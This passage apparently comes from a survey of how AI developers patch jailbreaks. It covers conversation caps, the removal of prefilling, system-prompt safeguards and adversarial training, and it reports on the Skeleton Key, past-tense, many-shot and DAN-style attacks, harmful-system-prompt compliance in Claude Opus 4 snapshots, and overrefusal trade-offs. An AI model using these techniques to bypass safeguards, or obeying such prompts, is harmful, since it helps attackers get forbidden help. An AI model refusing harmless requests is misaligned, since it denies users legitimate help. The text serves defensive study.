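Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing Chat conversations, introduced in February 2023, is a simple case. A cap doesn't have to be aimed at jailbreaks to affect them. Some jailbreaks, like Dave Kuszmar's trick with dates, need many turns, so ending the conversation after a handful of messages can stop them whatever their wording or subject. A role-play prompt that works in a single message is unaffected. The cap also means that anyone using the chatbot for a long piece of work has to start again and explain the task from the beginning.

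#### Writing the start of the model's answer

Anthropic's API used to let programmers write the first words of Claude's answer, which Claude would then continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this technique, called prefilling, for ordinary purposes such as helping to keep Claude in character during role-play. A programmer who wanted data in a strict format could also supply the opening bracket so that Claude would go straight to the data.

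Prefilling also helps attackers. A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, so if the answer already begins with a promise to help, helping is a more natural continuation than refusing. Zou and colleagues describe this as switching the model into a "mode" in which it produces the forbidden content, and their program searched for suffixes that would make the model begin its answer with such a promise. With prefilling, an attacker can type the opening instead of searching for a suffix that produces it.

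Prefilling forces a model to start its answer with chosen words, while an ordinary prompt can only ask it to. When Zou and colleagues asked models to begin with "Sure, here's", the attack success rate rose by about five percentage points on GPT-4 and stayed at zero on Claude. The models could refuse the requested opening along with the harmful content. With prefilling, a model can't refuse the opening, though it may still change course later in the answer.

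Anthropic stopped supporting prefilling in early 2026, starting with the Claude 4.6 models, as the software company Agno told its users in April (Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026)). For these models, the API returns an error if a programmer sends a conversation that ends with a message from Claude.

This check depends only on who wrote the last message, not on its content. An attacker gains nothing by paraphrasing the opening, translating it or putting it in code, since the API rejects every prefilled answer. A blocklist would have had to cover every way of starting an answer in agreement. Removing prefilling therefore blocks this whole family of jailbreaks on these models, including variants that nobody has thought of.

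Refusing prefilled answers doesn't stop attackers from looking for a prompt that leads the model to write an agreeable opening itself, as the suffixes do. Customers could also keep using older models that accepted prefilled answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method doesn't help a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because anyone running the model on their own computer can start its answer with any words they like.

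It is less certain that Anthropic withdrew prefilling to stop jailbreaks, though the effect on this family is the same either way. Prefilling was already incompatible with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers (Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*). As reasoning became a standard part of the models, a feature that skips straight to the answer may have become awkward to maintain.

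Removing prefilling caused problems for legitimate users. One programmer complained that it had disappeared without a notice period, and that anyone who had used it throughout their code would need a while to replace it (ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*). Anthropic advised rewriting the prompts or using structured outputs, a separate feature that holds answers to a set format. This advice works for programmers who wanted clean data, but it less obviously helps those who used prefilling to keep a character's voice.

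Some affected users may not have meant to prefill anything. In a forum post titled *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that Claude sessions ran normally for a while, then crashed with the new error after using up 130 paid credits. The user suspected that the tool had accidentally left one of Claude's messages at the end of the conversation. Agno had similar failures and fixed them by automatically adding a user message at the end.

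The programmer who complained about the lack of notice also published a workaround. It replaces the text that used to go at the start of the answer with a system prompt instruction telling Claude to begin with that text. This gives programmers back most of the convenience but helps attackers much less, because Claude is again free to refuse.

### Adding a line to the system prompt

The software copies the system prompt afresh into each new conversation, so an edited line can reach every user within minutes.

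The new line can also cover more than a blocklist entry of the same length, because it can describe a whole technique in ordinary language and leave the model to recognise examples, while a blocklist entry has to contain the attacker's words. A single sentence about "uncensored" characters, for instance, could in principle cover DAN and all its successors. One published system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXAI), tells the model to resist users who try to make it break its rules and lists common tricks, such as hidden queries in code, "uncensored" characters and claims that the model is in a special developer mode.

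Nothing in the software forces the model to follow an instruction in the system prompt. The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one continuous text, with markers to show where each begins. If the two conflict, the model's training determines which one it follows. The Grok prompt states that its safety instructions have the highest authority, but a user can type a similar statement.

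An episode from July 2025 shows the difficulty of fixing a model's behavior through its system prompt, though it did not involve a jailbreak. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's posts before it answered some questions. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling it to avoid searching in certain cases, and Willison (2025) noticed that the company later added "even when asked" to that line. Presumably the first version had left the model free to search if a user requested it.

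#### Skeleton Key

A jailbreak that Microsoft reported in June 2024 attacks the system prompt directly. The attacker asks the model to keep its guidelines but add a new one, under which it will answer every request and put a warning in front of anything harmful or illegal. He may also claim to be a trained researcher working in a safe setting. If the model accepts the change, he can ask for forbidden content in plain words.

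Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere on which Skeleton Key worked in tests in April and May 2024. The models complied fully with every kind of task Microsoft tried, including tasks about explosives, biological weapons and self-harm, so Skeleton Key was a universal jailbreak by any of the usual definitions.

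GPT-4 was the exception. It resisted the attack when the new guideline came in the user's message, but not when the tester put it in the system message. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4 could distinguish the two well enough to give the user's text less authority. OpenAI has trained later models to rank instructions in this way. Most products built on GPT-4 don't let users write the system message, so their interfaces blocked this attack without any change to the model. Programmers with direct access to the API could still use it.

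Microsoft protected models hosted on Azure with Prompt Shields, a filter that detects attempted jailbreaks before they reach the model. It also made "software updates" to the technology behind its Copilot assistants, but didn't describe them. It warned the other developers before publication and left them to decide what to do about their own products. Microsoft published no attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how well either repair worked, or whether Prompt Shields stopped paraphrases of Skeleton Key as reliably as the original.

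Microsoft recommended that companies building their own products on these models use the system prompt to tell the model to prevent any attempt to undermine its safety instructions. This seems a weak defense on its own, since Skeleton Key works by getting the model to revise its instructions and could get it to revise this one too. Microsoft also recommended filtering both prompts and answers, with the filters set to their strictest level, and monitoring for abuse with a separate AI system that the attacker's instructions would not influence.

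#### Grok 4

The best-documented use of a system prompt as a safeguard comes from xAI. According to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes. For Grok 4, xAI added a basic refusal policy to the system prompt, telling the model to decline requests that showed a clear intent to cause severe harm, along with a warning about jailbreaks. Grok 4 reasons in writing before it answers, and xAI could see it working through the policy. The company credits this reasoning with helping the model refuse more requests with clear harmful intent while still answering people who were only curious.

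xAI tested the result on thousands of harmful requests in six languages, using another model to grade the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks added.

| Share of harmful requests answered | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 1% |
| Jailbreak in the system message | 1% | not tested |

xAI did not run the last test on the web version, because users there can't write their own system message.

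xAI states in the card that the policy and the warning "greatly" reduced harmful answers, but it gives no figures for Grok 4 without them, so the low rates cannot be compared with a baseline. xAI also runs filters that reject requests about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, and did not report how much of the result was due to the system prompt alone.

SplxAI, an outside security company, attacked Grok 4 with no system prompt and found it "really easy to jailbreak". The model scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also without a system prompt, scored about 34% for security, which is poor but far better. When SplxAI gave Grok 4 a short, basic system prompt like one an ordinary software company might write, its scores rose to about 91% for security and 99% for safety.

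SplxAI sells tools for testing and strengthening AI systems, so it has some interest in a dramatic result. Its test also included a third condition, a "hardened" prompt that raised the security score slightly further, to about 94%. That score deserves the least weight because SplxAI's tool had repeatedly rewritten the prompt until the model resisted the attacks that had succeeded, which almost guaranteed a good score on them. The basic prompt was not tuned this way, so the large gain it brought is fair evidence that a few lines of text can stop many known attacks on a model that is good at following instructions.

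Grok 4 therefore had little protection when its system prompt lacked those safety instructions. Programmers who use a model through the API normally write their own system prompt or leave it out. To address this in its next model, xAI added a fixed reminder of the safety policy to the start of the system prompt in every API request (xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025)).

It is less clear how well the protection works against new attacks. The card describes the jailbreaks in its test as "common" strategies, and a model warned about common strategies should do well against them. Barton-Cooper reported his universal jailbreak to the company only two months after the card was published, so whichever version of Grok he used, near-zero rates on common attacks had not ruled out a new one.

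In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the thinking version of the next major version answered 7% of harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 2% when the tester added a jailbreak. One explanation is that the model recognised the jailbreak text and became more likely to refuse, much as GPT-3.5 in late 2023 refused even a simple sum inside a known jailbreak prompt. If so, the 2% reflects how well the model detects familiar attacks, and a prompt that doesn't look like a jailbreak wouldn't trigger the same reaction.

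Low rates in chat do not guarantee low rates elsewhere, either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of at most 2% for jailbroken requests in chat. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful tasks carried out with software tools, it reports 30%, compared with 14% for Grok 4. On AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious instructions can hijack a model while it is using tools, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. The increases are hard to interpret because xAI may have changed its safeguards or testing methods between the two cards, but both rates are still far higher than the rate in chat. xAI wrote that it would look into further measures for agents, such as monitoring them as they work.

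Developers can edit a system prompt quickly, but a bad edit reaches users as fast as a good one. In July 2025, around the time Grok 4 came out, Grok began producing racist and pro-Nazi text. People first suspected a line in its system prompt that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A few days later, xAI blamed a different set of prompts. Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who thought it was credulous to blame a prompt at all. Bicking argued that a small change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models that far. If so, the real weakness was in how xAI had trained the model.

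## What happens when attack prompts are added to the training data?

Blocklists and system prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Training the model on examples of an attack changes it, so the fix applies wherever the model is used. That includes programs whose developers write their own system prompts, which Grok 4's safety instructions had missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also compares system prompts with training, in discussing a different fault. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, OpenAI withdrew the update and adjusted the system prompt, then trained GPT-5 against flattery. The card notes that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than training.

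### The procedure

OpenAI was training ChatGPT on jailbreaks within months of its release. MIT Technology Review described a method it called adversarial training, in which one chatbot wrote attacks on another and OpenAI added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data, hoping that the model would learn to ignore them (quoted in Willison, March 2023).

In published studies, the developer first collects prompts that got past the safeguards, from user reports, chat logs, hired testers or an attacking program. A single prompt would teach the model little about the technique behind it, so the developer applies the technique to many other forbidden requests, usually by having a second language model rewrite them.

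Each attack then needs an answer for the model to learn. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used the same one-sentence refusal for every attack. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, describes a more careful method, in which a model wrote a detailed refusal to the plain version of each request and the researchers paired that refusal with the disguised version too. Sometimes the right answer is to carry on with the original task instead of refusing. For example, a translation program should still translate a user's text when it contains an instruction meant to hijack the program. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI, trained a model to respond to such text as though it had never seen the hijacking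 instruction.

The developer mixes these pairs with ordinary conversations and with harmless requests that look like attacks. The harmless examples penalise a model that refuses everything.

Developers train the model on the mix in two main ways, and often use both. In supervised fine-tuning, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the paired answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the software makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

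Finally, the developer tests the new model on attacks and harmless requests that were not in the training data. If the model trained on role-play prompts about drugs and the test uses role-play prompts about weapons, a good result shows that the patch covers role-play attacks. To find out whether the patch also covers other techniques, the developer has to leave at least one technique out of the training data.

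### What the training can guarantee

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for a harmful request, and a for an attack, which turns the request into a prompt a(x). The loss L(θ, a(x)) measures how badly the model responds. It is zero for a safe response and grows as forbidden help becomes more likely. A developer who wanted a model that no attack could break would look for the parameters that solve

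$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, a(x))\Big]$$

where A is the set of all attacks. The inner part finds the most damaging attack on each request, and 𝔼 averages the result over requests. The developer then chooses the parameters that make this worst case as mild as possible.

Nobody can compute that maximum, because A includes everything an attacker might type. A patch replaces A with a finite list of known attack prompts, p₁ to pₙ, and in practice also replaces the maximum with an average:

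$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, p_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} B(\theta, h_j)$$

The second sum runs over m harmless prompts. B is large when the model refuses one of them or answers it badly, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives these failures.

Suppose training reduces the average loss on the n known attack prompts to a small number ε. Since losses can't be negative, no single prompt can have a loss above nε, so if ε is small enough, the model responds safely to every known prompt. But the known prompts are only some of the attacks in A, so the worst loss among them is a lower bound on the worst loss over all of A, and the developer needs an upper bound. Two models can have the same loss on the known prompts even though one has learned to recognize their wording and the other has learned to recognize the underlying harmful request.

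If a tester tries 300 new attacks and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. This estimate applies to real attackers only if they draw from the same source as the tester, and a sensible attacker looks for a source the tester didn't think of.

For attacks that aren't in the training data, the developer relies on the model to generalise, which is sometimes reasonable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that safety training tends to carry over from one human language to another, even though nobody could include every harmful request in every language. Developers have to test whether it also carries over from a known jailbreak to a new one.

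### GPT-4 and its red team

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this kind of training for a commercial model in general terms. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to attack the model before release, and used their findings as training data. One expert's prompt got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical from kitchen supplies. OpenAI collected more data on requests of that type, and the released version refused.

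According to the report, OpenAI also tried to keep the model from refusing too much. During reinforcement learning, a copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style (evasive or rambling), forbidden content, or a safe answer. The model was rewarded for refusing harmful prompts and for answering prompts known to be safe. An early version had refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version advised against smoking and then suggested some places.

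OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed policy 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. These figures don't separate jailbreaks from plain requests. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked, and recommended monitoring for abuse and a process for improving the model quickly as further protection.

Independent tests suggest that the jailbreaks worked rather well. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 78% of Chen and colleagues' forbidden questions under the public AIM prompt. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) used harmful requests from the red-teaming sets that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to evaluate GPT-4 and Claude. The developers therefore already knew about these requests, but the researchers' new attacks still succeeded on every request in one such collection.

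### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that it had accidentally left a dataset out of the model's training. Early snapshots of the model were prone to following harmful system prompts. For example, when the system prompt cast Claude as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identity information in a simulated environment, and searched for nuclear material. A more targeted test used system prompts with instructions to deceive an app's users, such as by selling sham medical products through an app that gave medical advice. The early snapshots complied in almost every case.

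Anthropic found that it had omitted "the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts". The final model's compliance in the targeted test fell back to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

The accidental omission of this dataset comes close to a natural experiment, since no developer would normally leave a safety dataset out of its most advanced model's training on purpose. Claude Opus 4 still received Anthropic's other safety training, and the card describes it as normally having a strong aversion to harmful uses, but a harmful system prompt could override that aversion completely. This suggests that examples of ordinary harmful requests had not taught the model to refuse the same requests under a harmful system prompt, and that earlier Claude models had needed examples that included such prompts.

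However, Anthropic does not think the omission was the only cause, and writes that the repair took several types of changes to its fine-tuning methods. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the missing dataset would have achieved alone. The early snapshots are an imperfect control group because they were also unfinished in other ways. Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem, which is a stronger claim than the one in the card. On its website, Anthropic credited "multiple rounds of training improvements".

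The model's deference to harmful system prompts seems to have led Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, to advise Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot. Anthropic believes this deference explains most, but not all, of what Apollo found. It also believes the problem was fixed, based on its own tests of similar scenarios, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

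The final model still complied on rare occasions, generally when an attacker combined a harmful system prompt with extensive prefilled text, which often included detailed expert knowledge. An early snapshot was also seriously vulnerable to prefilling alone. Anthropic reduced this vulnerability with targeted training, but it remained slightly worse than in previous models. A year later, the API stopped accepting prefilled answers for the Claude 4.6 models, which blocked the attack on those models through the API instead of only making it less effective.

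The accident also shows a practical weakness of fixing jailbreaks with training data. A new model does not automatically retain what the previous one learned, so the developer has to remember to include the data again every time.

### How far the training reaches

#### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many models would answer a harmful request if it was reworded as a question about how people did such things in the past. They took 100 harmful requests, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one in the past tense up to 20 times, and counted the attack as successful if any rewording worked. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. It rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 74% on GPT-3.5. With a single rewording, the attack succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o.

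The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 394 past-tense prompts made from half of the requests, each paired with the stock refusal, and tested it on the other half. They kept the number of these prompts fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

| Attack prompts as share of training data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
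| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough for the patch to work on requests the model had not trained on, so it reached the second level, new prompts in the same family. But with the smallest share of attack examples that stopped the attack entirely, the model refused more than a fifth of borderline harmless requests. All the trained versions were trained on the same attacks, so the extra refusals at the bottom of the table come from having too few ordinary conversations in the training data. The 2% mix contained about 19,000 of them and the 30% mix only about 900. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

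The borderline requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones but weren't matched to them by tense. People who ask how something was done in the past are often students or historians, and a model trained this way might well refuse them more often than the table shows. The published results for the trained versions also cover only direct and past-tense requests, so we don't know whether the patch also lowered the success rate of future-tense rewordings, which was 25% on GPT-3.5 before the extra training.

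Two other results from the study suggest that defending a model against one family of attacks may not help with the next. The researchers tested older machine-made suffixes, like those Zou and colleagues published in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. According to one automated judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 1% to GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had evidently done something about the old attack, by training or otherwise, but it did not help with the new one. Past-tense requests also succeeded 98% of the time on R2D2, an open model whose makers had used adversarial training specifically against machine-made suffixes. R2D2 was already weak, answering 23% of the direct requests, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on one hard attack makes a model robust in general.

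OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, were not much better protected. They had been trained to reason about the company's usage policies before answering, yet rewording harmful requests in the past tense worked for 84% of the requests on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview. According to the researchers, the models often wrote in their reasoning that a request might be harmful, but answered it because it was about history. Their answers tended to be less specific, so some were less useful to an attacker.

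#### Many-shot jailbreaking

An attacker can make some jailbreaks stronger simply by making them longer. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long series of invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's own question. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt and continues it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a study led by Anthropic, measured how quickly the pattern takes hold. Their measure was the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, a number that falls as the answer becomes more probable. Leaving out a constant term that training hardly affected, it follows a power law in the number of invented conversations, n:

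$$\text{NLL}(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

C reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and the exponent α reflects how quickly it becomes more likely as conversations are added.

The researchers trained models to give harmless answers to attacks containing up to ten conversations, then tested them on attacks containing up to 30. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C and left α almost unchanged. Replacing as much as half of the reinforcement-learning prompts with attacks made no qualitative difference.

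If the attack succeeds once NLL falls to some level T, the formula implies that the attacker needs n = (C/T)^(1/α) conversations. Suppose α is 0.2 and training raises C by 20%. The attacker would then need 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as many conversations, such as 250 instead of 100. To add them, the attacker only has to write a longer prompt or have a program write one. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter post about the research, says that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

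Delaying the attack can be enough to stop it if the prompt has a maximum length. At the start of 2023, models could read roughly 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about as much as a long essay, so a patch that made the attack need a longer prompt than that would have stopped it. By 2024 some models could read a million tokens, so much longer attacks could fit. Anil and colleagues also found that combining the attack with other jailbreaks lowers C again, which undoes some of the benefit of training.

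Adding a written warning to the prompt before and after the user's text worked much better in one test. With 205 invented conversations, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. The warnings cut this to 2%, while putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt cut it only to 54%. The 2% result is more encouraging than most of the evidence on system prompts, perhaps because the second warning came after all the invented conversations, just before the model answered. But the researchers left the effect on ordinary users for future work and reported no false-positive rate. The test also covered only one type of request and doesn't show how well the warnings would work against an attacker who knew about them.

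Anthropic had put some mitigations in place by the time it published, and preferred methods that classify or alter the prompt. It doesn't seem to have solved the problem through training since. A year later, many-shot prompts got harmful advice from Claude Opus 4 about 25% of the time on one of the study's tests, almost exactly as often as from Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 3.7. That figure is for the model alone, and Anthropic said its most important protections were separate from the model. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested several kinds of fine-tuning and of input sanitization, which changes the prompt to remove whatever makes the attack work. Each method helped only incrementally when used alone.

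#### Teaching a principle

The past-tense and many-shot studies trained models on the attack they were trying to stop. Wallace and colleagues tried to teach GPT-3.5 the more general rule of obeying the developer's system message over the user's message, and the user's message over text from web pages and tools. They argued that language models treated every instruction as though it had full authority. The idea of ranking instructions came from operating systems, which give some programs more authority than others.

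The developers used two kinds of examples to teach the model to follow lower-level instructions unless they conflicted with higher-level ones. For the first, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels of authority, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second, they used a language model to write lower-level instructions that conflicted with higher-level ones, then trained the model to ignore the conflicting instructions, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed otherwise. They compared the result with a version of GPT-3.5 that had received similar training without these examples.

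The trained model did better on every main security test, by up to 63%. The researchers deliberately left some kinds of attack out of the training data, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords from the system message, and malicious instructions from tools other than the web browser. The model also became more robust to these, by up to 34%, and by over 30% for jailbreaks. Writing the same rule into the system prompt of an untrained model helped much less, which fits OpenAI's later comment that system prompts have a limited effect.

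This study provides the section's best evidence that training can reach the third level, attacks from families that the developer left out. However, the training and test attacks were less separate than this suggests. One of the paper's examples of an instruction that the model learned to refuse is a user telling it "You are now DAN", so the training data may have included short prompts similar to the jailbreaks in the test.

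The trained model became too cautious. It did worse than the comparison model at answering innocent questions about its system message, and it refused more harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers had designed both tests to be difficult and did not expect ordinary users to notice a difference. They also thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

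OpenAI still uses the method. GPT-5 ranks messages at three levels (system, developer and user), and OpenAI tests whether a user can extract a secret or make the model say a forbidden phrase. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models did worse on these tests than its predecessor, and OpenAI promised a fix. OpenAI did not explain the decline, whereas Anthropic had traced a similar one to a missing dataset. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the approach to five levels and gave more serious violations more weight in training.

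#### Training on thousands of tactics

Developers who can't find a general rule can still add more attacks to the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* searched real chat logs for tricks that users had invented and grouped the 105,438 instances it found into 5,688 distinct tactics. It then had language models disguise harmful requests by combining two to seven tactics at a time. The resulting dataset contains 262,000 prompts with answers, covering harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. The disguised harmless prompts use the language of a jailbreak to ask for something innocent.

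They then trained an open model, Llama 2 7B, on 300,000 general examples with different kinds of safety data added, and tested each version on three sets of prompts. One set contained human-written jailbreaks like DAN, from Shen and colleagues' research. The other two contained new disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, from the researchers' own method.

| Safety data added | DAN-type jailbreaks succeed | New attacks from the same method succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused |
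|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public data, including DAN prompts | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Plain requests only | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and disguised | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The second row shows a narrow patch: adding DAN prompts to the training data cut the success of DAN-type jailbreaks by more than half but made almost no difference to other attacks. In the third row, a model that had learned to refuse plain requests still complied with most disguised ones, which supports the natural interpretation of Claude Opus 4's fault.

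The last two rows are the most useful to a developer deciding what to put in a patch. Without harmless examples, the model blocked nearly every new attack from the researchers' method but also refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. It had apparently learned to refuse anything written like a jailbreak. Adding the harmless examples fixed this with very little downside. It also had the less obvious effect of cutting the success rate of DAN-type jailbreaks from 36.7% to 14.0%. This is probably because a model that sees harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise has to learn to look past the disguise, and that skill carries over better to prompts from another source. If this is right, developers who add harmless look-alikes to reduce false positives also make the patch work against more kinds of jailbreak.

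The model lost little of its general ability, scoring 1.7% lower on one standard test and 7.7% higher on another. About 2,000 safety examples brought a significant improvement, but in a smaller experiment the model needed up to 60,000 to respond properly more than 95% of the time.

Even this model did worse on attacks from elsewhere (14.0%) than on attacks from its own training method (1.7%). The 14.0% figure may make the model look safer than it is, because some of the users whose chat logs supplied the tactics had probably pasted in DAN prompts. The researchers also used a small model from 2023, and commercial developers don't publish experiments that add and remove parts of their safety data.

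### Training the model to give safe answers

A refusal is all-or-nothing, so a model trained mainly on refusals has to judge what the user wants. Jailbreaks exploit this by disguising the user's intent. OpenAI acknowledges that a focus on refusals can make a model brittle against such prompts, and for GPT-5 it adopted a different approach called safe-completion training.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, describes two stages. The model first learns to reason about the text of OpenAI's policies. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to how dangerous they are, and rewards answers that help the user directly or point them towards something safer. A question about a dangerous pathogen might get a general explanation without the laboratory details. The grader scores the content of the answer, so a convincing cover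 story should matter less. In terms of the formula for a patch, OpenAI has changed the loss L but still has to train on a finite list of prompts.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments. It reports safer answers to dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and less severe failures. Milder failures matter for jailbreaks too, because an attacker gains less from a successful jailbreak that produces only general information, as with o1's vaguer answers to past-tense requests.

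There is less sign that the method made GPT-5 harder to jailbreak. OpenAI put forbidden requests inside known jailbreaks and measured the share of responses that were not unsafe. On requests about non-violent crime and other illicit activity, the larger GPT-5 model scored 99.5%, compared with 98.5% for o3. The faster GPT-5 model scored 93.4%, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o. OpenAI described both pairs as roughly level. o3 already scored at least 98.5% in every category, so the test could show almost no improvement over it. Because the test used only known jailbreaks, it also could not show how GPT-5 would respond to new ones.

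*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal-based safety as often shallow, and reports a growing line of work that replaces plain refusals with answers that explain the problem and offer alternatives. Its own method changes what the model writes when it refuses but not which requests it refuses, so it would make refusals more useful without stopping any more jailbreaks.

Anthropic has begun to automate the repair work by having Claude train models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks covering ten categories of alignment failure. In every category, Claude found a fix that improved the target benchmark score without reducing the model's other abilities. This could make training patches much faster to produce. But a benchmark is a finite list, and a program that optimises for it is even more likely than a human team to overfit to it, so the developer would still need to test each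 fix on attacks that neither Claude nor the benchmark's authors had supplied.

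## How is a safety classifier updated after a report?

Retraining a safety classifier is faster than retraining the main model, and it has fewer side effects because the classifier performs only one task. The developer can retrain it on the reported attack and put it back in front of the unchanged model. People who never ask about the forbidden subject should see no difference.

Speed was one reason for moving repairs into classifiers. Another was that when Anthropic trained the main model on successful attacks, what the model learned did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The paper also compares the layers of protection on a sample of prompts that paid attackers had written to get help with chemical, biological and other weapons. A model with no safety training gave forbidden help in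 about 16% of cases, and one with safety training in about 14%. Adding a classifier that read the prompts cut this to 2%, and adding a second one that read the answers cut it to 0.5%.

The comparison is a little unfair to safety training because the attackers had often reworded their questions until little in them was plainly harmful, which left the trained model with less to refuse. The rewording is probably also why even the model without safety training scored only 16%. Still, the gap between 14% and 0.5% is large.

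Classifiers also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which used ten months of real chatbot conversations, found that detectors trained at one point in time did poorly against newer jailbreaks. A developer that relies on a classifier therefore needs a routine for updating it.

### Turning one attack into a thousand

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed such a routine. Attackers had publicly broken many new defenses within hours of their release, so the researchers suggested that developers stop waiting for a defense that withstands everything, and instead learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The procedure has five steps:

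1. The developer finds at least one successful attack, through monitoring or a report.
2. A language model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes new prompts that use the same strategy to make other harmful requests. The researchers call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts at it for each strategy.
3. The developer retrains the defense, or gives it new instructions, using these invented attacks and a set of harmless prompts.
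4. If the defense is a trained classifier, the developer resets its threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.
5. The developer tests the result on new attacks and on harmless prompts.

The second step needs a model that will write jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues used an open model from Meta and made it comply by prefilling the start of its answer, a technique that Anthropic later removed from its API. Many of the results were poor. In one case, a Skeleton Key variant that should have asked for a bomb asked for a household device to warn the neighbours of an emergency. The researchers trained on about 1,000 attempts per strategy, so they seem to have kept nearly all of them. Some harmless questions were therefore probably labelled as attacks in the training data.

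#### What counted as a new attack

The researchers tested the procedure on three chat models, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier that reads prompts. They used six published attack strategies. For each strategy, they tested the updated defense on more attacks of the kind it had already seen and on a modified version of the strategy, which they called "out-of-distribution".

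| Strategy | What the defense had seen | What the modified version changed |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A program rewords the request until it works | Adds translated and misspelled words and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | The request is hidden in a table or a piece of code to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Also asks the model to open by agreeing |
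| Many-shot | The prompt contains many invented conversations | Contains more of them |
| Crescendo | The user moves towards the forbidden subject over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | The request is in one of two codes | Uses Morse code |

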